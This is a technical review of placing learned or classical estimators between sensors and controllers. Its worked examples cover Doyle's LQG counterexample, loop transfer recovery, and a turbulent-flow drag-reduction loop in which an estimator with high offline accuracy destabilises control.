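# Learned Preprocessing of Corrupted Sensor Data in Control Systems: Performance, Error and Verified Safety

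## Background: sensor, front end, controller and proof

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it in the state its designer wants. A thermostat uses a thermometer and a boiler, and a self-driving car uses cameras and a steering motor. Sensor errors affect the system's actions, so engineers have long filtered sensor signals before a controller uses them. Today the filter is often a neural network trained on examples to improve bad readings. Learned preprocessing places such a network between the sensor and an unchanged controller.

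### The loop

Control engineers call the physical thing under control the plant. Its condition at a given moment is the state, x, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. A sensor turns the state, together with surroundings such as light and weather, into a reading. The front end turns the reading into an estimate of the state, x̂, or, where the reading is an image, into a cleaner image. The controller, also called the policy, turns that output into an action, u. The plant then moves:

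next x = f(x, u), with u = π(x̂)

Here f is the dynamics, the rule that determines how the plant's state changes, and π is the controller. After each action, the sensor reads the new state and the cycle repeats. This is called a closed loop because each action affects the next reading. An error in one reading can therefore keep affecting the system after the action it corrupts.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a car of this kind. Two neural networks, YOLO for detecting vehicles and LaneNet for finding lane markings, reduce the camera image to two numbers: the distance to the car ahead and the offset from the centre of the lane. A controller computes throttle, brake and steering from those numbers without using the image. This split is standard in control theory, where under suitable assumptions a designer can work out the best estimator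 and the best controller separately without losing performance.

### How readings go wrong

Sensor corruption is any difference between what a sensor reports and what it would report under the controller's design conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes by origin for cameras, radars and LiDARs (laser range scanners). As hardware wears out, pixels die, a weakening laser diode shortens the scanner's range, and failing timing electronics drop whole frames. The environment can interfere, for example when fog scatters laser light, low sun dazzles a camera, or a radar echo takes an indirect path and produces a "ghost" obstacle on an empty road. Firmware can have bugs, and calibration can drift, with heat for instance, so that a working sensor points slightly the wrong way. The taxonomy has a separate category for several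 causes acting together. An attacker can also cause some of these faults deliberately.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes a fault (an abnormal condition) from an error (a gap between the measured value and the correct one) and a failure (the intended behaviour stops). A front end tries to reduce the error before a failure follows, without repairing the fault itself, such as a dead pixel. The standard also distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. This matters for a front end because a filter can average out a flicker but has little information for correcting a camera that is misaligned by two degrees, since every image looks normal.

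Possenti and colleagues also released 94 software routines that inject such faults into driving data at four levels of severity. Injecting faults into recorded data shows how the readings change, but not where the car would have gone in response.

### Why designers leave the controller alone

An alternative to restoring corrupted readings is to train the controller itself on them until it tolerates them, as much work in visual control does. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* that tolerance does not recover lost detail that an action may depend on. Restoration also has a practical advantage, because a restorer can be trained on pairs of images made by damaging clean ones, whereas retraining a controller takes demonstrations or trial runs. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models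 by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) uses restoration for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its restorer sits immediately before the policy and learns to invert the corruption.

Some front ends use no learning. In one experiment in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies in changing conditions, a module detects near-black, nearly rectangular patches covering at least 0.2% of the image, fills them in from the surrounding pixels and smooths the result. Across 1,800 runs comparing the policy alone with two versions of the module, restoration raised success in the disturbed runs and changed it little in the undisturbed ones.

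Fang and colleagues measured a larger effect in simulation. Rain, haze, noise, blur and other image corruptions, which changed within a single run, lowered a controller's average score from 769 to 562. Their learned restorer raised it to 730, recovering about four fifths of the loss. However, the controller had been trained on images with the background removed in the same way the restorer removes it, so the two were designed to work together.

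Another reason to leave the controller unchanged is that a retrained controller must be tested or certified again. Existing test results and any proofs still describe an unchanged controller, but they cover the inputs it received at the time, and the front end changes those inputs.

### What a safety proof contains

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that every behaviour of a stated model satisfies a stated property, whereas testing checks only some runs of a system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts verification with falsification, which searches for a run that violates the property. Failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

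A proof about a neural controller needs a model of the plant, a set of starting states, a property, and a horizon, which is the length of time the property must hold. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks from the yearly ARCH competition for verification software, including one for adaptive cruise control. In that benchmark, the model consists of equations for the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, with a term for air drag. The front car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. The front car then brakes. The property is that the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, and the horizon is five seconds. The controller, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each, sets a new acceleration every tenth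 of a second. All four competing tools proved the property, each in under four seconds.

The tools work with the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from the given starting states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method. Computing the set exactly is generally intractable for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, so the software computes a simple shape, often a box, that is guaranteed to contain every state after one step. It then uses that shape as the starting set for the next step. If none of the shapes contains an unsafe state within the horizon, the system is proved safe over that horizon from the given starting states.

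Each box is somewhat too big, and the excess accumulates. In the ARCH benchmark on spacecraft docking, simulated trajectories looked stable, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA grew very large, and CORA returned "unknown". Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the same property only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. That proof covers only the smaller range, so readers need to check the starting set as carefully as the verdict.

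Some proofs establish safety for all time, not just over a finite horizon. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If it contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system always stays safe. Control barrier functions are a common way to find such sets.

A verification result applies only to the model used, whatever the method, and a small change in the model can change the result. In the ARCH pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that a network issuing a new command every 0.05 seconds brings the pendulum into a target range within half a second and keeps it there. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously. Under that assumption the same network fails, and in a simulation from one corner of the starting set the pendulum does not reach the target range in time.

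The model should also include the sensor, but most proofs leave it out. Sasaki and colleagues describe controllers that take the plant state x itself as input. For the docking benchmark, the organisers altered an earlier training procedure so that the network received the full position and velocity. The unicycle benchmark, which models a simple car, includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001, but it acts on the car's acceleration and leaves the measurement exact. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that the verification literature has concentrated on the case where the sensor reading equals the state.

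Size is one cause. The ARCH networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, while a single 84-by-84-pixel colour image, the format Fang and colleagues use in simulation, contains 21,168 numbers. The other cause is that nobody can write down a formula for the image a camera returns at a given position in a given fog. Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a generative network, and they state that the guarantee then applies to the real system only to the extent that the network reproduces real images accurately.

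### From front-end error to action error

Suppose someone has proved a controller safe when it receives the true state, and a front end now supplies x̂ = x + e instead, where e is the estimation error. The first thing to work out is how wrong the action can be. The Lipschitz constant of a function, L, is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a difference in its input. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies the definition to neural policies with noisy observations, and for a front end it gives

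size of the action error ≤ L × size of the front end's error

With L = 0.7 and a front-end error of at most 0.1, the action is off by at most 0.07. Halving the front end's error halves this bound, which is where most of the intuition that a more accurate front end means better control comes from. The bound also suggests training controllers to have a small L, although *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that imposing a single L on the whole input space can keep training from reaching the best controller.

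The bound covers a single step. The next state inherits the difference, the plant may magnify it, and the next action adds a difference of its own. A proof in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) carries the calculation through T steps. If two runs start from the same state and their actions never differ by more than Δu, their states differ by at most

Lu × (1 + Lx + Lx² + … + Lx^(T−1)) × Δu

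where Lx is the factor by which the plant can magnify a difference in state and Lu the corresponding factor for actions. If Lx is below 1 the sum levels off. If it is above 1 the sum grows exponentially with the length of the run.

A second difficulty, which no choice of constants removes, is that a front end's offline error, its error on recorded data, describes only the states in the recording, and the system may visit others once the front end influences its actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a network learns to copy an expert controller from recorded demonstrations. It proves that the copy's error in operation can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even when the plant itself damps disturbances and both expert and copy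 are smooth. A controller behind an imperfect front end resembles such a copy because it does nearly what the original would have done. The parallel is loose, because the theorem depends on a learner that does not know the plant's dynamics, and sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the effect. The result is still a reason for caution in judging a loop by its errors on trajectories it did not generate.

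### A loop in one variable

A plant with a single number as its state shows all of this with school arithmetic:

next x = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.7x̂

Without control (u = 0), x grows by a fifth at every step, so a deviation of 0.1 passes 1 after 13 steps. When the controller receives the true state (x̂ = x), it makes the next x equal to 0.5x. The deviation halves at every step, so the set of x between −1 and 1 is invariant.

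Now let x̂ = x + e. The loop becomes

next x = 0.5x − 0.7e

If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.7|e| in size. It is guaranteed to stay in that range exactly when the front end's error |e| is at most 5/7, about 0.71. At this limit, a worst case is x = 1 with an estimate of 2/7, which produces the action −0.2 and a next state of 1 again. The proof of invariance no longer holds for larger errors, but these need not be disastrous. For example, a constant error of −0.8 can carry x out of the proven set, but x then settles at 1.12.

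The loop also shows that the one-step bound is a poor guide to how far the state deviates. If the errors are at most 0.1, the action errors are at most 0.07. With Lx = 1.2 and Lu = 1, the T-step formula then allows a deviation of 1.8 after ten steps. The real deviation never exceeds 0.14, because the controller keeps responding to it and the formula ignores this feedback. The order of the errors matters too, even when their average size is the same. A constant error of 0.1 shifts x by 0.14, while an error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 makes x swing by less than 0.05.

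A small Lipschitz constant does not necessarily make a controller more tolerant of estimation error. If the controller's gain falls from 0.7 to 0.3, each estimation error disturbs the action less than half as much, but the controller also corrects more weakly, and the error budget shrinks from 5/7 to 1/3.

One instructive case is a front end that always reports a quarter of the true value. On recordings of the healthy loop, where x stays between −0.1 and 0.1, its error never exceeds 0.075, about a tenth of the budget. When this front end runs in the loop, x grows by 2.5% at each step and the error grows in proportion. Starting from 0.1, x is outside the proven set after 94 steps.

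Miao and colleagues use a general form of the budget, the perception contract, which lists the outputs that the front end may give for each state. The loop must stay in its invariant set as long as the outputs are on the list, and the real front end must keep to the list. Program analysis can establish the first condition, but the second rests on data and is the method's weak point. A correction that acts on the riskiest state compatible with the estimate kept the system safe in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the camera-based system had become unsafe. The researchers think that in the other 12, the front end's real behaviour probably broke the contract they had learned from data.

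Adding a front end to a working controller raises three questions. Does the system perform better with the front end than without it, on both corrupted and clean readings? If one front end is more accurate than another on recorded data, does the system also behave better with it? If the controller has a safety proof, does the proof still cover the whole system, and if not, what would someone have to show about the front end to restore that coverage?

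## The Kalman filter: an optimal estimate that removes a guarantee

Control engineers faced these questions in the 1970s, with front ends that were not learned. Their plants were linear, meaning that the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the action. Their front end was the Kalman filter, the most accurate estimator possible under its assumptions. In this setting, algebra is enough to show how an accurate front end can remove a controller's guarantee.

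### The regulator and its margins

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a controller for a plant of the form

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B how the action affects it. The designer chooses weights Q and R, and the regulator minimises the total over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a penalty on deviation plus a penalty on effort. The answer is a fixed rule, u = −Kx. The gain matrix K comes from solving an algebraic equation, the Riccati equation.

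This rule also tolerates modelling errors that the designer never considered. Suppose the actuator acts m times as strongly as the model assumes. The range of m over which the loop stays stable is its gain margin. *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), the final report of a Honeywell research programme for the US Office of Naval Research, gives the regulator's gain margin as at least −6 decibels to infinity, so m can fall to one half or rise without limit. The phase margin is at least 60 degrees, so the loop can tolerate an extra lag of a sixth of a cycle before it becomes unstable.

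A plant with one state variable shows where the half comes from. Let the rate of change of x be ax + bu, with a positive, so that x grows without control. The Riccati equation then gives

bK = a + √(a² + b²Q/R)

which is more than 2a. The loop is stable when mbK exceeds a, and that holds for every m from one half upwards.

Designers still rely on these margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares a regulator with a rival design for an aircraft and finds that both have equally large margins at the operating condition it computes. However, only the regulator's margins hold at every flight condition without a separate check. The study also adds an observer that estimates disturbances, which leaves the margins at the control inputs intact but limits the allowable increase in the yaw-rate measurement gain to 32 decibels, or about 40-fold.

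### What the filter adds

The regulator needs every state variable, and sensors rarely supply them all. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ and corrects it with each reading y:

rate of change of x̂ = Ax̂ + Bu + G(y − Cx̂)

The first two terms predict the motion from the model and the action just taken. The matrix C turns a state into a reading, so y − Cx̂ is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The filter gain G sets how much this difference changes the estimate. It is large when random disturbances to the plant are strong and small when the sensor is noisy. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), no other estimator has a lower mean squared error. Together, the regulator and filter form a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

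Write x̂ = x + e, as before. Leaving out the noise, the combined loop is

rate of change of x = (A − BK)x − BKe

rate of change of e = (A − GC)e

The error equation does not contain x, so errors decay at a rate that depends only on the filter, and x then follows the regulator's own stable loop. The regulator and filter are therefore stable together whenever each is stable separately. By the separation principle, the combination is also optimal, so a designer can compute K without considering the noise and G without considering the controller.

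Both conclusions assume that the filter's model matches the plant. If the actuator acts m times as strongly as the filter assumes, the error equation gains a term:

rate of change of e = (A − GC)e + (m − 1)BKx̂

Each control action now produces an estimation error, which changes the next action. In *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator*, Ursu and Toader (2026) derive the matrix that governs the state and the error for a plant with one state. The entry through which the state affects the error is zero when the model is exact. A mismatch in A, B or C makes it non-zero, which creates an unintended second feedback path.

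### Doyle's counterexample

John Doyle asked in 1978 how much of the regulator's margin survives this extra path. His answer in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, a paper of barely two pages written for Honeywell, was that "there are none". The proof is a single example with two state variables:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of strength σ that acts on both variables, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. The regulator minimises q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal action is −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

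Now let the actuator's true gain be m while the filter still assumes 1. Stability depends on a polynomial of degree four, and all its coefficients must be positive. Its constant term is 1 + (1 − m)fd, which is positive only if

m < 1 + 1/(fd)

With f = d = 10, which corresponds to q = σ = 60, the LQG loop becomes unstable if the gain rises by more than 1%. The full stability test shows that m must also stay above about 0.93. If the same regulator received the true state, it would be stable for every m above 0.2. At m = 1.02, the state's deviation in the LQG loop doubles about every 16 time units.

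Larger values of q and σ shrink the window towards zero. A large q makes the regulator act forcefully, and a large σ makes the filter rely heavily on its readings. Doyle notes that designers had often used both informally to make a loop less sensitive. Even with small values, the loop in this example can never tolerate a gain increase as large as 6.25%, because f and d always exceed 4.

The margins can be even smaller when the controller acts in discrete time steps. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version of the example in which the controller updates its action every 0.1 seconds. That loop is stable for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007 and has a phase margin of 0.07 degrees.

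Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, call their variant of the example contrived, but they add that similar sensitivity appears in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. Practical problems also appeared before the theory. Noll, in *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)*, recounts that in 1975 an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in a simulation of rough seas. Trials on an F-8C aircraft in the same year were disappointing. For a model of an active vehicle suspension, Ursu and Toader quote a tolerable increase in carried mass of 382% for the regulator with the true state and 3.31% for LQG.

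LQG controllers can still be robust despite Doyle's result. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller computed from a slightly wrong model still stabilises the plant if the model error is small enough. How small depends on the plant, so the designer has to check each case, as Doyle advised.

The same fragility makes a controller harder to learn from data. Lee and colleagues derive a lower bound on the extra control cost of any learning algorithm given N recorded runs. In their variant of Doyle's example, the bound grows a thousandfold when the sensor noise variance and the penalty on control effort both fall by a factor of 100, while the cost of the best controller approaches a constant. Under these conditions, a better sensor makes the controller harder to learn because the optimal design becomes more aggressive and more sensitive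 to small errors in the model.

### A denoiser that lowers the error and loses the loop

In Doyle's example the filter fails because its model is wrong. A front end can also destabilise a loop by using no model of the dynamics at all. The calculation below is a constructed illustration, not a result from the literature. It uses the one-variable loop from the background section,

next x = 1.2x − 0.7x̂

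where the proof of invariance tolerates estimation errors of up to 5/7. The gain of 0.7 is itself an optimal regulator gain, for the cost 0.56x² + u².

Suppose the sensor adds noise with variance 3. The designer has recordings in which x averages zero with variance 1, and fits a linear denoiser that multiplies each reading by a constant c. Its mean squared error is

(1 − c)² × 1 + c² × 3

The first part comes from shrinking the true signal and the second from the noise that remains. The sum is smallest at c = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, where it equals 0.75. The raw reading has a squared error of 3, so the denoiser cuts it to a quarter.

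Apart from the noise, this is the same front end as the one in the background section that output a quarter of the true value. Here least-squares fitting produces that scaling, which looked like an arbitrary defect in the earlier example. The loop factor becomes 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 1.025, so the state diverges. With the raw reading, the factor is 0.5. The noise still disturbs the state, but the state's variance settles at 1.96.

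The denoiser also adds error when the sensor is working perfectly. It turns a clean reading of 1 into an estimate of 0.25, and this error of 0.75 exceeds the budget. The unfiltered reading would have no error.

The state diverges because the denoiser's remaining error is systematic. When noise dominates, a large reading is usually a small state plus a large noise value, so the best guess lies close to the average. This guess understates every real deviation, so the controller corrects too weakly at each step. The raw reading has much larger errors, but they are independent from one step to the next, and the loop partly averages them out. Mean squared error counts both kinds of error alike. The denoiser is also more accurate than the raw reading only while x stays within about 2.2 of zero, and the diverging state eventually leaves that range.

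The result depends on the noise variance and the choice of recordings. The loop is stable if c exceeds 2/7, so with these recordings the denoiser is safe as long as the noise variance is below 2.5. If the recordings came from the loop running on raw readings, where x has variance 1.96, the best c would be 0.395. The loop would then be stable, and the variance of x would fall to 1.56.

A Kalman filter avoids this failure because it models the dynamics. It multiplies its last estimate by 1.2, adds the last action, and moves the result about 31% of the way towards the new reading. If no disturbance acts on the plant, its squared error settles at 0.92. That is worse than the denoiser's score on the recordings, yet the filter gives the best control:

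| Front end | Squared error on the recordings | Variance of x in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 3 | 1.96 |
| Denoiser, c = 0.25 | 0.75 | grows without limit |
| Kalman filter | 0.92 | 1.45 |

The filter still makes the loop less tolerant of a weak actuator. With the raw reading, this loop stays stable until the actuator's strength falls below 29% of its assumed value. With the filter, the limit is 61%. But the filter also raises the upper limit from 3.1 to about 14 times the assumed strength. The loop has an upper limit even without the filter because the controller acts in discrete steps. Lee and colleagues point out that discrete-time regulators have no uniform margins even when they receive the true state.

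Telescopes are a real example. In adaptive optics, deformable mirrors cancel the blur caused by the atmosphere, and sensors measure the blur that remains. *Closed-loop stability and performance analysis of least-squares and minimum-variance control algorithms* (2005) examines a minimum-variance estimator followed by an integrator, a controller that accumulates its corrections. The estimator is optimal for uncorrected turbulence, but the closed loop is unstable. Pseudo-open-loop control fixes this by adding the mirrors' known contribution back to the readings, so that the estimator receives the kind of signal it was designed for. Shrinkage causes error even when the loop is stable. *MORFEO control strategy* (2026) describes a telescope controller that corrects noisy components of the blur less strongly, which prevents it from amplifying noise but leaves a permanent residual error.

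### Giving up accuracy to recover the margin

Doyle's paper ends by suggesting that a less accurate filter might give a more robust loop. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned the idea into a procedure, now called loop transfer recovery. While computing the filter gain, the designer pretends that the plant suffers extra disturbances entering through the actuator. In the form that Harvey and colleagues give, the designer replaces the real disturbance intensity W₀ with

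W₀ + ρ²BVBᵀ

where V is any symmetric positive definite matrix and ρ is an adjustable number. The filter then relies less on its own prediction of what an action did and more on the readings. As ρ grows, the margins approach those of the regulator with the true state. Harvey and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate.

The fictitious noise must enter where the actuator acts. In Doyle's example, increasing σ makes the loop less robust because w also acts on x₁, which the actuator does not reach directly. If the designer instead computes the filter for a disturbance on x₂ alone and keeps f = 10, the actuator's gain can rise to 3.1 times its nominal value at an assumed disturbance strength of one million, and to about 72 times at one trillion. However, a strength of one million also raises the filter gain for x₂ from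 10 to more than 1,000, so sensor noise enters that estimate about a hundred times more strongly.

For this reason engineers usually settle for partial recovery and accept poorer control of slow disturbances. Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025), in *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications*, explain that full recovery requires a loop with an infinite gain margin, which no real system can maintain when there is noise. Full recovery also generally requires a minimum-phase plant. Plants that first move the wrong way in response to a command are a common example of those that don't meet this condition. Noll adds that the original LQG cost, which the controller was supposed to minimise, gets worse as recovery proceeds.

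Recovery can also make the loop more robust to one error but less robust to another. In the suspension figures that Ursu and Toader quote, the recovered controller tolerates a 523% increase in mass, more than the regulator using the true state, but no decrease. That regulator and the plain LQG controller both tolerate any decrease.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that a similar trade-off is unavoidable for one kind of mismatch, a sensor that is noisier than the designer assumed. They consider linear filters with a constant gain, on plants that are stable without control, and define a filter's sensitivity as how fast its squared error grows with the extra noise. The lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the permitted error under the assumed noise rises. The Kalman filter is at one extreme, and a filter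 that ignores the sensor is at the other, with no sensitivity and the largest error. Their motivating example is a simulated car whose camera-based position errors follow one distribution in clear weather and another in rain. They prove the trade-off only for estimation, and their evidence that it carries over to control is numerical.

Later robust control made tolerance part of the design objective. H-infinity methods minimise the worst amplification of a disturbance over all frequencies instead of an average cost. Mahinzaeim and Mehran judge them "only moderately successful" in engineering practice, despite their mathematical maturity. Noll proposes a mixed method that minimises the original LQG cost subject to a limit on sensitivity. It is as robust as a recovered controller and performs much better, but the designer must solve a harder optimisation problem and can no longer compute the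 regulator and filter separately. Lee and colleagues note that certain badly conditioned systems, and some with unstable zeros, lack robustness under any controller.

All these remedies require a model of the plant and a controller whose equations the designer can adjust. A neural estimator has no single gain matrix to retune. In turbulent flow control, accurate learned estimators have also made the control loop diverge.

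## Turbulent flow: an accurate estimator that destabilises the loop

Designers mostly judge a neural estimator by its error on recorded data. In *Offline accuracy is not enough*, Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) tested their estimator on a turbulent flow. It matched recorded data almost perfectly, but when the controller relied on it, its estimates lost all correlation with the real flow within 20 control cycles.

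### Opposition control

Fluid moving along a wall exerts friction on it. In turbulent flow, small vortices near the wall cause much of this friction by carrying fast fluid towards the surface. Opposition control, which Choi, Moin and Kim proposed in 1994, works against these vortices with a wall that can blow fluid out or suck it in at every point. The controller sets

velocity at the wall = −w

where w is the speed at which fluid moves away from the wall, measured on a "detection plane" a short distance above it. The wall sucks where the fluid above is rising and blows where it is descending. In slower turbulent flows this cuts friction drag by 20 to 25%.

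Measuring w is difficult because practical sensors sit on the wall. They can measure the shear stress, the friction force per unit area, both along the flow and across it. The front end must turn these two readings into an estimate of w at every point of the detection plane.

Researchers measure such flows in viscous units of length and time, computed from the fluid's viscosity and the friction at the wall. The simulated channel is 180 length units deep, and the detection plane is about 14 units above the wall. One control cycle, in which the system reads the wall, estimates w and sets the wall velocity, lasts about one time unit. The largest eddies take about 185 time units to turn over, and Cavallazzi and colleagues require a working controller to last 1,000. With the true w, their controller reduces drag by 22.7%.

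Their estimator is a neural network with about 277,000 parameters. It carries memory from one cycle to the next, because a single snapshot of the wall does not determine the flow above it. They trained it on about 5,000 cycles of a simulation under exact opposition control. On held-out data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true w, which leaves less than 3% of the variance unexplained.

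### Why the loop collapses

Once the estimate replaced the true velocity, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five time units and reached zero within 15 to 20. Shortly afterwards the simulation diverged, meaning its values grew without limit. A real flow could not do that, but by then the wall was no longer opposing the vortices. The controller never delivered a smaller but still useful drag reduction.

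The errors grow in the flow. The controller only reverses the sign of the estimate, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and does not magnify them.

Part of the problem is that the network learned from a flow under exact opposition control, and that flow starts to change as soon as the wall velocity is slightly wrong. The system's own actions therefore cause distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and operating data. They also make the wall readings less informative. Under exact opposition control, a linear estimator can use the wall readings to recover about 85% of the energy in the larger motions at the detection plane. Under imperfect control, the share drops to about 45% within one cycle.

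The rest of the problem starts at fine scales. Any velocity pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths, and for waves shorter than about 16 length units, the network's estimate no longer agrees with the truth and contains slightly too much energy. These waves carry so little of the recorded flow's energy that the excess has no measurable effect on the correlation or the training loss. But in the loop, the wall imposes them on the fluid. Viscosity cannot remove the added energy within one cycle, so the energy at fine scales grows about a hundredfold in ten cycles. This energy contaminates the wall stresses that form the network's next input, which makes the next estimate worse and adds still more fine-scale energy. The shrinking denoiser in the previous section destabilised its loop by underestimating the state, whereas this network adds motion that the flow does not have.

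The offline data contained a warning sign in the form of excess energy. Comparing the energy at each wavelength shows this excess clearly, but averaging over all wavelengths hides it.

### Damping only delays the collapse

Engineers often stabilise a loop by weakening the signal that drives it. Cavallazzi and colleagues tried averaging each estimate with earlier ones and, separately, smoothing the estimate across the wall. For this comparison they replaced the network with a simpler linear estimator that uses a single snapshot of the wall.

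Without damping, this estimator had the best correlation in the early cycles but diverged soonest, near 33 time units. Averaging over time extended the run to about 66 units but lowered the correlation throughout. Smoothing across the wall had a similar effect. No version reached a tenth of the required 1,000 units. Run length alone is also a poor measure of quality, since a controller that did nothing would never diverge.

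### Filtering and retraining

The remedy that stabilised the loop applies two operations to the network's estimate. A low-pass filter removes waves shorter than about 24 length units, leaves those longer than about 74 untouched, and fades out those in between. The cutoffs come from the energy spectrum of the training flow, so they need no tuning for stability. The remaining waves are then rescaled so that their energy at each wavelength across the flow matches that of the training flow. This changes the height of the waves but not their position.

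In Cavallazzi and colleagues' tests, which lasted 200 time units, the untreated network increased drag by 4.3%. Rescaling alone reduced drag by 17.9%, the filter alone by 16.8%, and the two together by 21.6%, nearly as much as control with the true velocity. *Machine-learning-based feedback control for drag reduction in a turbulent channel flow* (Park and Choi, 2020) had reported a similar result with a filter. Its networks, trained on uncontrolled flow, had offline correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 but also produced too much fine-scale energy when used for control. A low-pass filter then gave drag reductions of up to 18%.

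The loop remained stable over 1,000 time units, but the drag reduction gradually fell and averaged only 14.6%. The flow had settled into a state that was still outside the training data, with velocity fluctuations at the detection plane about 50% stronger.

The researchers therefore retrained the network on 1,000 cycles from this imperfect loop, using the true w from the simulation as the target. The retrained network produced a slightly different flow, so they repeated the procedure with data from that flow. Dataset aggregation, a method from robot learning, also trains on the states that the learner itself produces. Filtering has to come before retraining because the unfiltered loop collapses before it can supply enough data.

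| Source of w for the controller | Result over 1,000 time units | Average drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| True velocity | Steady | 22.7% |
| Network, untreated | Correlation lost within 20 units, then divergence | None |
| Network, filtered and rescaled | Stable, drifts downwards | 14.6% |
| The same, retrained once | Stable, drifts downwards more slowly | 21.0% |
| The same, retrained twice | Steady | 19.7% |

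The network retrained once performed better on average than the network retrained twice, but its performance was still declining during the test. The final controller keeps about 87% of the ideal drag reduction. In operation, the wall velocity it applies has a correlation of only 0.80 with the velocity it should oppose, compared with 0.987 for the original network offline. Cavallazzi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to fine-scale motion that the wall readings do not capture.

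They did not test large disturbances, other flow speeds or other sensor layouts. They suggest that the procedure suits laboratory experiments, but retraining needs the true velocity on the detection plane. A laboratory could get this velocity only from the off-wall sensors that the network is meant to replace, or from a sufficiently faithful simulation.

Another approach is to replace the fixed controller with a learned one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed Neural-operator Predictive Control for Drag Reduction in Turbulent Flows*, trained a flow model and a controller together on data from the flow that the two produced. In simulations at a similar flow speed, their system reduced drag by 42.1%, compared with 17.4% for opposition control using the true velocity and 15.6% for a network that imitated opposition control from wall readings. The larger reduction comes from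 a different control strategy, so it does not show that joint training would produce a better front end for opposition control.

### What is special to turbulence

The wall readings lack some of the information that the controller needs, and a better network cannot supply it. In *From wall observations to turbulence* (2021), the estimated flow is nearly identical to the true flow very close to the wall, but from the buffer layer outwards it deviates sharply, except in the largest structures. Opposition control places its detection plane in the buffer layer, and the well-reconstructed region becomes thinner as the flow becomes more turbulent.

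A longer memory helps only up to a point, because turbulence is chaotic. *From limited observations to the state of turbulence* (Zaki and Wang, 2021) shows that almost identical readings can come from entirely different earlier states of the flow. This is the reverse of the butterfly effect, in which almost identical states lead to very different futures.

The effect of estimation errors also depends on the actuator. The simulated wall acts on a grid of 256 by 256 points, so it can pass very fine-scale errors directly into the flow. A robot arm has only a few joints, and its inertia smooths out rapid errors. Distribution shift caused by a system's own actions, however, can occur in any closed loop.

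### Where offline error does predict control

The clearest counterexample is a simulated wheeled robot. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) tested six state estimators with one fixed path-following controller under 24 conditions of varying sensor quality. The estimators were dead reckoning, which uses only wheel and gyroscope data, a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear motion, and four versions with learned corrections. The rank correlation between an estimator's error on recorded runs and the robot's distance from the path with that estimator in the loop was 0.923, where 1 means identical rankings. The estimator with the lowest offline error also performed best in the loop in 19 of the 24 conditions. Choosing by offline error added only about 5 millimetres of tracking error on average, compared with choosing the best estimator in the loop.

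Two features of the robot experiment favour this result. The estimators' offline errors ranged from 0.09 to 1.50 metres under normal sensing, which makes them easier to rank. The robot also measured its position relative to fixed landmarks, which remain useful when it strays from the path, whereas imperfect control of the turbulent flow made the wall readings less informative.

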